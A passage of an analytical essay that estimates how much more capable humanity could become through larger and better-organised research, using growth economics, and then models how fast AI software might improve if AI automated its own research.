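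More contact isn't always better. Derex and Boyd (2016) found that groups whose members could all see each other's work developed less complex solutions than groups split into subgroups with occasional contact. When everyone can see the current best answer, people tend to abandon their own approaches, including some that might have led to a better answer. An organisation that wants new ideas may therefore benefit from keeping some teams apart for a while.

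These experiments are reasonable evidence that larger groups can preserve and improve difficult skills. But a laboratory generation lasts minutes and the largest group had 16 members, so we can learn little from the experiments about what happens when a population grows from one billion to eight billion.

### Do more people mean faster progress?

Population and technology can also drive each other. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) describe how larger populations produce more inventors, whose inventions allow the population to grow further if nothing else holds it back.

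The economist Michael Kremer used this loop in 1993 to explain a million years of population growth. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, and that everyone can use the invention. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed that for most of history better technology increased the population rather than income per person, because families had more surviving children whenever food was plentiful. Together, these assumptions imply that a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate.

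That is roughly what happened until recently. World population took more than a thousand years to double from its level in the year 1, but less than forty to double from three billion in 1960. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had by far the highest population density, followed by the Americas, with Australia and Tasmania far behind. The population of the much smaller Flinders Island had died out.

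The evidence is suggestive, but the early population figures are educated guesses, and five regions is a very small sample. The Old World also had more domesticable plants and animals, which would have helped its population grow even without more inventors.

The loop couldn't have continued for ever anyway. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to past population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in the 1960s at around 2% a year and has since more than halved, because richer people chose to have fewer children. Kremer allowed for this in his model. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow faster.

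### The research equation

Kremer's simplest model assumes that inventions do not get harder to make as technology advances. Economists now often use a more general equation for progress:

growth of *A* = α *S*^λ *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Its growth is expressed as a percentage per year. *S* is research effort. The parallel-work exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The difficulty exponent β describes how quickly further percentage gains get harder as technology advances. α covers everything else that affects how productive research is, including how well people organise it.

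To find the long-run growth rate, suppose research effort grows at a steady rate *g*_S and technology at a steady rate *g*_A.

1. *S*^λ then grows at λ*g*_S, which speeds up progress.
2. *A*^(−β) shrinks at β*g*_A, which slows it down.
3. For growth to stay steady, the two effects have to cancel, so λ*g*_S = β*g*_A.

Therefore

*g*_A = (λ/β) × *g*_S

The returns ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the ratio is one third and that effort doubles every 25 years, technology doubles every 75 years.

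The sign of β matters most. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is above zero, steady growth requires more and more research.

### How much harder has progress become?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested whether β is zero. It measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. It then divided the technology's growth rate by this number to get research productivity, which would stay constant if Romer's assumption were right.

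"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity, the growth in technology per unit of research effort, fell in almost every area it examined. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years, while research effort rose 23-fold. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort. The growth of technology itself slowed only modestly, by a little under half (a factor of 41/23 ≈ 1.8), because the country did so much more research.

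Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up for more than four decades, but by 2014 it needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to do so. The figure depends on which companies' research counts, and Bloom and colleagues got 8 with a narrow definition and 26 with a broad one.

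| What was improving | Annual change in research productivity | β, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of listed companies | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research. In the version of the study published in 2020, the estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1. This gives a returns ratio of about 0.32, so each doubling of cumulative research effort raises technology by about 25%.

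Research productivity fell faster in computer chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is much lower for chips because it compares that fall with how much the technology improved. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8%, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the economy, the figures are roughly 1.5% and 5%, so β is about 3. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because the industry did so much research.

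How fast human capability grows depends on what we count. The returns ratio is about 5 for transistors and 0.3 for the economy's productivity. Neither directly measures what people can achieve together. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't let its users solve problems twice as hard, and productivity figures may miss benefits that people don't pay for.

The result also depends on the assumption that λ is 1. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work, as rival laboratories often do. Bloom and colleagues defend their choice partly by pointing out that they weight researchers by their wages, so hiring less talented ones adds less to their measure of effort. They also think duplication matters less when research expands gradually. Kremer considered values above 1, in case researchers help each other enough to outweigh the duplication.

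The choice of λ hardly matters for long-run growth. The data show how fast technology grew for a given growth in research effort, which determines the ratio λ/β much more precisely than either number separately. If λ were 0.75, β would have to be about 2.3 instead of 3.1, and the ratio would still be 0.32. The separate values matter much more when the number of researchers suddenly increases.

### Are ideas the problem?

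One objection is that constant percentage growth is a strange thing to expect. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, points out that doubling chip density today means adding far more transistors than it did in the 1970s, so it naturally takes more people. By a rough calculation, density rose about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 was adding over 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point, and say a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection changes how we should describe the result, but it doesn't change the returns ratio.

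A more serious challenge came in May 2026 from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues. They separated turning research into ideas from turning ideas into growth, which Bloom's team had treated as a single step. They measured ideas by patents, which they linked to census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021.

The first step showed little sign of getting harder. Patents per dollar of research rose, after adjusting for inflation, and so did two measures that give more weight to important patents. Firms that increased their research spending also got more from it than they used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its spending would have gained about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 40%. (These figures come from Fort's estimated elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48, which are correlations and may not show what extra spending would cause.)

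The second step didn't weaken either. A 10-percentage-point rise in the growth of a firm's stock of patents was associated with 1.2 points of additional growth in sales per worker in the first period, and 3.7 points in the last. The growth that patents couldn't explain did decline. Fort and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including changes in regulation and competition. Firms may also benefit less from each other's ideas than they once did.

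This matters for the ceiling because the two explanations have different remedies. If ideas are harder to find, there is a limit to how much better organisation can help. If large companies are keeping rivals from using good ideas, governments could change the rules, and growth might recover without any change in researchers' abilities.

Fort's results don't quite refute Bloom's, though. Many ideas never become patents, and Fort and colleagues admit that the unpatented ones may be more important and increasingly hard to find. They answer the worry that patents have become less valuable by pointing to the steady link between patents and growth. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because a firm can benefit from a patent by taking customers from its competitors, and the economy as a whole gains less from that than the firm does. Above all, growth still slowed while research effort rose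 23-fold. Whatever the reason, research as currently organised has needed ever more effort to keep the economy growing at the same pace.

Other explanations fall somewhere between the two. According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that research productivity fell because less suitable people moved into research as it expanded, in which case the decline should be temporary. Others blame a shortage of research equipment. The blog Nintil suggests that firms may have become worse at research, but it also notes a follow-up study that applied Bloom's method to Germany and China. Research productivity declined in both countries, so purely American causes are unlikely to explain all of the decline.

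### What happens when the number of researchers stops growing?

Between 1930 and 2015, the population of the United States grew about 2.6-fold, while its research effort grew 23-fold. Most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of the country's resources to research. The share of people who do research can keep rising for a while, but in practice it would stop well short of 100%. After that, research effort can grow only as fast as the population.

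World population currently grows by a little under 0.9% a year. If research effort grew at that rate, a returns ratio of 0.32 would give long-run technological growth of just under 0.3% a year, and technology would take about 240 years to double. Even this assumes that the population keeps growing, but the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100.

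The decline may not stay slight. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers what happens if it continues. (He is one of Bloom's co-authors, not the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors' ages.) Women in high-income countries already have about 1.7 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. In one outcome, which Charles Jones calls the "Empty Planet", knowledge and living standards stop improving while the population gradually disappears. In the other, the "Expanding Cosmos", population, knowledge and living standards all keep growing.

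Suppose technology is growing at 1% a year today, λ is 1 and β is 3.1. The table gives the level of technology in each case, relative to today's.

| Research effort | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 1.8 | 7.2 | 36 | None |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | None |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

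If research effort stays constant, technology has no ceiling, but after 1,000 years it would be growing by only 0.03% a year. If effort shrinks, there is a ceiling because people will only ever do a finite amount of research. Under these assumptions, humanity would never reach even twice its present level of technology. The problem with the first row is that 1% annual growth for 1,000 years would multiply the number of researchers by about 22,000.

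Over the first century, however, the three cases are close. A declining population seriously limits what people could achieve in a thousand years, but it makes much less difference to what they could achieve by 2126.

None of these paths is inevitable. Fertility might recover, and research by AI systems could add to *S* however few people there were. But acting too late could rule out the better outcomes. In the working-paper version of *The End of Economic Growth?*, where families choose how many children to have, a society can reach the Expanding Cosmos if it switches to the best policy early enough. If it lets its population shrink for too long first, even an ideal planner may be unable to escape the Empty Planet.

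The equation also sets no maximum for technology, so the first two rows show no ceiling partly because the equation assumes there isn't one. Suppose there were a maximum at 100 times today's level, and growth slowed in proportion to how much of the distance people had already covered. The maximum would currently reduce growth by about 1%, from 1% a year to 0.99%. Nobody could detect a difference that small in economic data, so we can't use past growth to determine whether a distant ceiling exists.

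## How much more capable could unenhanced humanity become?

We can't infer a distant ceiling from past growth, so an estimate has to start from what people could still change. Very few researchers have published such an estimate. Most who discuss the question write about how quickly organisations could improve or where they waste effort, and rarely give numbers.

### Could organisations improve fast enough to matter?

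Bostrom considers networks and organisations one possible route to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, lists the improvements he has in mind: better communication channels, better incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways to pool information. He thinks a large connected system of people, such as the internet, might become superintelligent.

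However, Bostrom expects this to be slow. He describes the rate at which any system improves as the effort people put into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he rates the recalcitrance of organisations as high, because people already put vast effort into improving them and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He allows that organisations might start to improve much faster, but doubts that even the most radical change could cause anything quicker than a slow takeoff, since people run organisations and can only work at human speed.

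At 2% a year, organisations take 116 years to improve tenfold. At 10% a year, they would still take 24 years. Bostrom would call either a slow takeoff.

One objection is that "human speed" is vague, because organisations contain machines as well as people. Trading firms buy and sell shares far faster than a person can read a price. But their programmers still take days or weeks to improve the software, so the firm learns much more slowly than it trades. Bostrom's conclusion seems right for any improvement that requires people to think, learn or persuade each other. But it concerns how fast organisations can improve, not how far they could get in a few centuries.

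### Do organisations already improve themselves?

More than a decade ago, the information scientist Sebastian Benthall argued on an online forum that organisations already do what people fear from a self-improving AI. Many pursue their goals far better than any individual could, and they use their profits to buy computers, hire analysts and fund AI research, which makes them better still.

One reply was that organisations have the same limits as the people in them, whose brains have to fit inside their skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that companies have warehouses full of computers too. A critic responded that Google's staff, not its data centres, make the company's decisions, so its ability to improve itself still depends on those staff.

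The same critic argued that if an organisation could easily become much more powerful, it would have done so already, since most organisations want to. Another participant pointed out that everything has improved by only a finite amount so far, which is no evidence of how much more it could improve.

Easy improvements sometimes go unmade because no one can make the change alone, as with Swedish drivers, or because managers don't know what they are missing. The economist Nicholas Bloom and several colleagues gave free management advice to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. The advice covered routine matters such as tracking stock and recording defects, and it raised productivity by 17% in the first year. The firms had wanted higher profits even before they received the advice. But a 17% gain from catching up with standard practice is far too small to count as an explosion.

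Readers of *SRG 4* disagreed about the ceiling. One thought that organisations probably couldn't become much more "superintelligent" than they already are. Another thought that a team of people with ever better narrow AI had no upper limit. The first replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Both could be right, because they were assuming different tools. When estimating a ceiling on what people can do, it makes more sense to leave out AI that does most of the thinking.

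### Why groups may be easier to improve than individuals

In the early 1990s the physicist Michael Nielsen expected computers to make individuals cleverer, much as calculators do. Computers turned out to help groups far more. Nielsen (2008) suggests in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence* that this is because people who work together have to express their thoughts in symbols, which computers can process, while private thoughts stay in the brain. For example, Google's search engine, which Nielsen would keep over his calculator, uses the links that people put on their web pages to work out which pages others will find useful.

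His argument explains why progress was easy, but not how far it can go. Software can only use what people write down, and experts can't put everything they know into words.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who develops software for group discussions, is much more ambitious. In a guest article for VentureBeat (2024), he describes an experiment in which groups of 35 randomly selected people answered IQ test questions together, with AI helping to manage the conversation. The groups scored 128 on average, higher than about 97% of individuals. Rosenberg hopes much larger groups could reach "collective superintelligence" and keep up with AI for a while.

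A score of 128 is impressive for a group of average people, but probably no better than its best member would score alone. On a bell curve, the cleverest of 35 random people would score about 132. In an earlier experiment, groups of six to ten people scored 114, while their best members would have scored around 120. So far the software seems to have recovered ability that the groups already had, but it may still be useful because a group often doesn't know who its best member is.

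### How much effort does science waste?

Yudkowsky thinks civilisation uses its brainpower very badly. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend much of their time on other things. Some scientists may never contribute anything important, and bureaucracies discard good ideas or steer talented people towards minor problems. He doesn't estimate the total waste.

If 10 million of the world's 8.2 billion people are researchers, and each spends 20 hours a week on research itself, humanity devotes about one hour in 7,000 to it. But no reorganisation could increase research 7,000-fold, since people have to sleep, grow food and look after children. Civilisation's apparent inefficiency compared with an ideal machine is therefore a poor guide to how much it could improve.

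Yudkowsky also claims that science benefits surprisingly little from having more scientists. In his judgement, there was no more progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were vastly more scientists. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. If progress didn't speed up because problems got harder, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before, better organisation won't help much. He thinks the scientific process is more likely to be at fault. For instance, established scientists may block new ideas until they retire. Or an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", so everyone else stops trying to do anything important. He doesn't find this second theory especially plausible.

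Yudkowsky uses the point to argue that AI could overtake civilisation easily. It also implies that people could do much better if they fixed the process. There is some evidence that established scientists hold others back, though the problem seems fairly small. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that when a star of the life sciences died early, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8% more in the star's field.

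### Could science be a million times more productive?

Phil Goetz gave one of the few explicit estimates in a comment on *Superintelligence 5*. Using four lists of important advances, he calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, in line with the number of journals, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised. He argued that researchers in a field can read only so many papers between them, and that most of their attention goes to a few people whose work is already well known.

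Goetz thought there would be perhaps a million times as many scientific advances each year if they had kept pace with resources. If so, solving science's organisational problems would have an effect similar to a fast takeoff, without any AI.

This is very hard to believe. Goetz's analysis was unpublished, and he didn't explain how a decline of at most 10,000-fold implied a possible gain of a million-fold. A list of great discoveries may also include a similar number from every period, however much progress each one made, because people judge importance by comparison with other work of the time. Another commenter asked whether science would advance as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, as Goetz's view seems to imply.

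The same commenter had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories to do, and they won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking two sheets with an insulating layer between them, attaching wires at exact positions and then destroying the surface underneath, without leaving a blemish. He had done one of the easy experiments himself, and better organisation wouldn't have let anyone do it for the first time again.

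### Are human experts close to the limit?

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), asks how much better than people an AI could become at predicting which actions will achieve its goals. Some writers think the answer is not much, because the world is too unpredictable. In weather forecasting, small errors in the measurements grow over time. If they doubled every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead would require measurements 32 times as precise. (The doubling time is only an illustration.)

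Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but points out that their existence doesn't mean humans are close to them. His main evidence is about how people become experts. Experienced firefighters or chess players mostly recognise a situation and know what to do, which they learn through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and test pilots also become skilled, because they soon find out whether they were right. In some professions, including clinical psychology and stockbroking, feedback is so poor that experienced people do little better than novices.

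Sotala was writing about AI, but the comparison also suggests how people could improve. His list of badly performing professions includes intelligence analysts, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers became very good at similar questions when organisers scored their forecasts. Other professions could probably benefit from scoring their predictions too. But a judge may never learn whether a verdict was correct, and someone planning for 2075 will wait decades to find out whether the plan worked.

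### A rough estimate

These arguments don't give us a number, so the following estimate is only an illustration. It covers research, because economists have an equation that converts research effort into progress. The low and high values are judgements based on the evidence below. The estimate excludes modern AI and assumes the population stays the same.

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, and there are probably between 9 and 12 million today. If every country had roughly the same share of researchers as rich countries do now, there would be about 40 million. A share slightly above South Korea's, which is among the highest in the world, would give 80 million. A high value would be 180 million, or 5% of the world's workers. No country comes close to that share, and reaching it would require many people to leave jobs that others depend on.

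**Undiscovered talent.** Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and their colleagues linked American patent holders to tax records. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and early test scores explained less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families. They called the missing inventors "lost Einsteins" and estimated that America would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

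Talent also goes to waste in poorer countries. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared people who had achieved the same score in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers. Those from low-income countries went on to publish about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from rich countries.

Finding lost Einsteins is partly how the number of researchers would grow, so multiplying that number by four again would be double counting. The estimate therefore includes only the change in how good the average researcher is. The average researcher could become twice as good if selection became much better, or half as good if research had to recruit people less suited to it.

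Finding more talent would also increase the amount of research more than it would improve the best results. If only one person in ten currently gets a real chance, giving everyone a chance would raise the ability of the world's best researcher by less than half a standard deviation.

**Organisation.** In a 2018 survey, American scientists with federal grants estimated that they spent 44% of their research time on administrative requirements. Eliminating them all would make these scientists about 1.8 times as productive, though some of the paperwork presumably prevents fraud or dangerous experiments. Choosing better problems and duplicating less work could raise productivity further. The Indian experiment suggests a smaller gain, a factor of about 1.2. A factor of three seems a reasonable high value, but there is little evidence for it.

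Better databases, instruments and ordinary software might double what a researcher can do, or they might add nothing beyond the improvements already under way.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers today | 12 million | 10 million | 9 million |
| Researchers who could be at work | 40 million | 80 million | 180 million |
| Increase in number | ×3.3 | ×8 | ×20 |
| Average ability | ×0.5 | ×1.25 | ×2 |
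| Organisation | ×1.2 | ×2 | ×3 |
| Tools | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×2 |
| **Total research effort** | **×2** | **×30** | **×240** |

The extremes are unlikely, because all four factors would have to turn out badly or well together.

### What would thirty times the effort achieve?

Under the research equation, thirty times the effort would make research 30^λ times as fast, where λ is the parallel-work exponent. Nobody has measured λ well, so the table gives results for a low value and a moderate one. The final column shows how much higher technology would eventually be than without the extra effort, assuming a returns ratio of 1/3.1.

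| Research effort | Speed-up if λ = 0.4 | Speed-up if λ = 0.75 | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ×30 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| ×240 | 9 | 61 | 6 |

In the middle case, research becomes 4 to 13 times as fast, but the level of technology ends up only about three times as high, because progress gets harder as technology advances. If effort jumped thirtyfold and then stayed constant, people would make the same discoveries in the same order, but discoveries that would take a century at today's level of effort would take about 8 to 26 years. People would also reach the difficult later discoveries sooner, so growth would slow down.

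The benefit arrives slowly. If technology would otherwise grow by 1% a year, thirtyfold effort would make it about 25% higher after ten years with the low λ, or 66% higher with the moderate one. After a century, it would be 2.2 or 2.6 times as high as without the extra effort. Technology keeps rising either way, so the factor of three is not a ceiling on it.

Treating every improvement as extra effort may be too pessimistic. Adding researchers leads to more duplicated work, but a scientist who spends less time on forms doesn't necessarily add to the duplication. If the gains from organisation and tools applied in full, research would go about 7.5 or 17 times as fast, and the level of technology would eventually be 3.4 to 5 times as high.

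### Which numbers matter most?

The middle estimate of 30 is most sensitive to the number of researchers. Varying that factor alone gives estimates from about 12 to 75. Varying only average ability gives 12 to 48, varying only organisation gives 18 to 45, and varying only tools gives 20 to 40.

The estimate for the number of researchers has a wide range mainly because it is unclear how much research societies would be willing to pay for. The estimate for organisation is uncertain because we don't know what is possible. Its range of 1.2 to 3 leaves out views like Goetz's. If better organisation could make research a thousand times as productive, the total would be 15,000 instead of 30, and research would go roughly 50 or 1,400 times as fast. The history of graphene and the steady rise in research effort both make this implausible, but they don't establish that three is the maximum.

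The value of λ matters as much as any of these factors. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.75 more than triples the speed-up from a thirtyfold increase in effort. A sudden expansion would probably be less efficient than a gradual one, because it takes years to build laboratories and train experienced supervisors.

The estimate is also weak evidence about the hardest single problem people could solve. A society with thirty times the research effort would solve many more problems, but others might still require an insight that no human brain can have.

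### How much could people change in a few years?

Most of those gains would take a generation or more, since the additional researchers first have to grow up and train. In the short run, the ceiling depends on people who already have the skills. The best evidence of what those people can do comes from crash programmes, in which a government spends heavily to reach one goal quickly.

The American army took over the development of the atomic bomb in 1942 and tested one in July 1945. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people. President Kennedy proposed landing people on the Moon in May 1961, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, landed them there eight years later. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken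 about four years.

These programmes saved time partly by accepting waste. The Manhattan Project built plants for several ways of producing bomb material before anyone knew which would work. Apollo's engineers tested all the stages of the Saturn V together on its first flight instead of one at a time, which risked losing the whole rocket.

The successes also depended on earlier discoveries. Physicists already knew how to split uranium atoms, and researchers had worked for decades on mRNA, the molecule used in the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines. Where the basic science is missing, money achieves less. In 1971 President Nixon signed a law that greatly expanded cancer research, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but the American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. *Superintelligence 6* notes that rich countries sharply increased funding for renewable energy research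 around 1980, but graphs of progress in the technology show surprisingly little response, and some are almost straight lines. This example is a reminder that the famous programmes are famous because they worked, though it rests on a quick look at a few graphs, and research may take decades to pay off.

A crash programme can also recruit the best people from everywhere else, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists. Humanity as a whole can't do this, because if every field had its own Manhattan Project, the projects would compete for the same people.

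Many trained people could be recruited, though. The US Census Bureau found that only 28% of graduates with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics worked in those fields. Many of the others would need retraining, and many already do useful work. As an illustration, suppose a determined effort could increase the number of researchers by a factor of 1.5 to 3 within a few years, better organisation added a factor of 1.1 to 2, and tools added at most 1.3. Total effort would then be 1.7 to 8 times as large, and research would go 1.2 to 4.7 times as fast across the two values of λ.

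The vaccine programme achieved a similar speed-up, about fourfold compared with the mumps vaccine. But it targeted only one disease, governments were ready to pay almost any price, and many laboratories put other research aside to help.

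## How fast could AI capability grow during a takeoff?

Human research can't expand quickly, because every additional researcher takes decades to grow up and train. But a developer that has trained one AI system to do a researcher's job can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The copies can also work on improving AI, and each improvement then makes the AI researchers better too. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on this feedback loop.

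### When the researchers improve themselves

The research equation was

growth of *A* = α *S*^λ *A*^(−β)

In most fields research effort, *S*, depends on how many people do research, which better technology does little to change. Now let *A*, the level of technology, be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and suppose that AI does all the research. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, so *S* = *cA* for some constant *c*, and

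growth of *A* = α(*cA*)^λ *A*^(−β) = α*c*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the returns ratio λ/β is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months. If β is 0.3, the ratio λ/β is 2, and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last. If β is 1.2, the ratio is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 52% longer than the last. The table shows how long software would take to improve by various amounts at these two ratios and at a ratio of 1.

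| Improvement in software | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 10 months | 15 months | 3.4 years |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 14 months | 2.5 years | 31 years |
| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 16 months | 5 years | 2,000 years |

These are illustrations. With a ratio of 2, the software would become infinitely good after about 16 months, which is impossible, so the equation must stop working before then. But it could be roughly right for several doublings first, which might be enough to matter.

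### Is the ratio for AI software above 1?

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for computer chips, a range too wide to help much in guessing the ratio for AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that the software had probably improved faster, so the ratio is probably above 1. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even on the same chips.

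Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the ratio by adjusting a figure from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI had estimated that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort.

| Reason for the adjustment | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
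| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers keep improving systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger machines to exploit | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. (Their ratio also includes an allowance for how much research depends on thinking rather than computing power.)

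The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the first one, the final figure would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. That adjustment requires converting extra capability into an equivalent number of copies, which nobody knows how to do precisely. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't have much faith in the specific numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would mistake its formality for evidence, since several inputs were guesses by five employees of AI companies. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that earlier estimates suggest a ratio above 1, but that the data are too weak and the models too crude to settle the question.

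### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research would speed up by less than the 900-fold increase in thinking, because copies working side by side would duplicate some of each other's work and would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

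In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, λ is 0.6, and thinking and computing power matter equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^(0.6×0.5), or 2.8, times as fast. Having researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. The effect is larger because a researcher who speeds up doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The two changes together make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

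They conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent rate, when more computing power and better software each contributed about half. In the simulations, computing power stays constant, so all the progress has to come from software.

In a worked run of their equations, nearly all of the acceleration comes from the sudden arrival of a huge, fast workforce, and the feedback mostly stops progress from slowing down again. Software has recently doubled about every three months, and an eightfold jump in pace would cut that to 11 days. With a ratio of 1.2, the next doubling would be about 3% quicker than the first. The ratio also falls as software approaches its limit. If that limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement away, the pace would peak after about six doublings,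 13% above its level just after the jump. Software would double about 22 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before.

Estimates of the limit are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden think software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient as it was when AI first automated the research. Part of their argument is a comparison with people, whose brains perform the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations to learn what they know as adults. If the first automated researcher needs 10²⁸ operations to train, matching human learning would make it 10,000 times as efficient. Human learning may also be far from the limit, because a brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but gets only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years, whereas AI developers usually give a system many more examples than it has connections.

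### How fast is the supply of AI research growing?

Developers also buy more and better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. Another decade at the rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

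The spending trend looks the least likely to last, since ten more years of it would multiply spending by about 9,500. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of any given job to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate how fast AI research effort could grow once it rivals human research effort. The cost of running a system at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run such systems grows 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year as the year before, whereas human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

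They describe AI's effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. They seem to have compared annual percentages, 2,400% with 4%, which exaggerates the difference. It is fairer to compare doubling times. AI's effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so AI's grows about 80 times faster. They also count better software as additional AI researchers but don't count better tools as additional human researchers. Correcting this would narrow the gap, but human tools would have to improve at an implausible rate to close it.

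A bigger uncertainty is when AI research effort will match human research effort. Running 25 times as many copies of an AI doesn't help with a step that none of them can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that AI would probably match human effort within two decades. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total. They calculate that a 600-fold increase in total research effort would fit a century of technological progress into a decade, or 10,000-fold after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. By their estimates, growth in the conservative scenario would far exceed both requirements.

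### What happened when growth sped up before?

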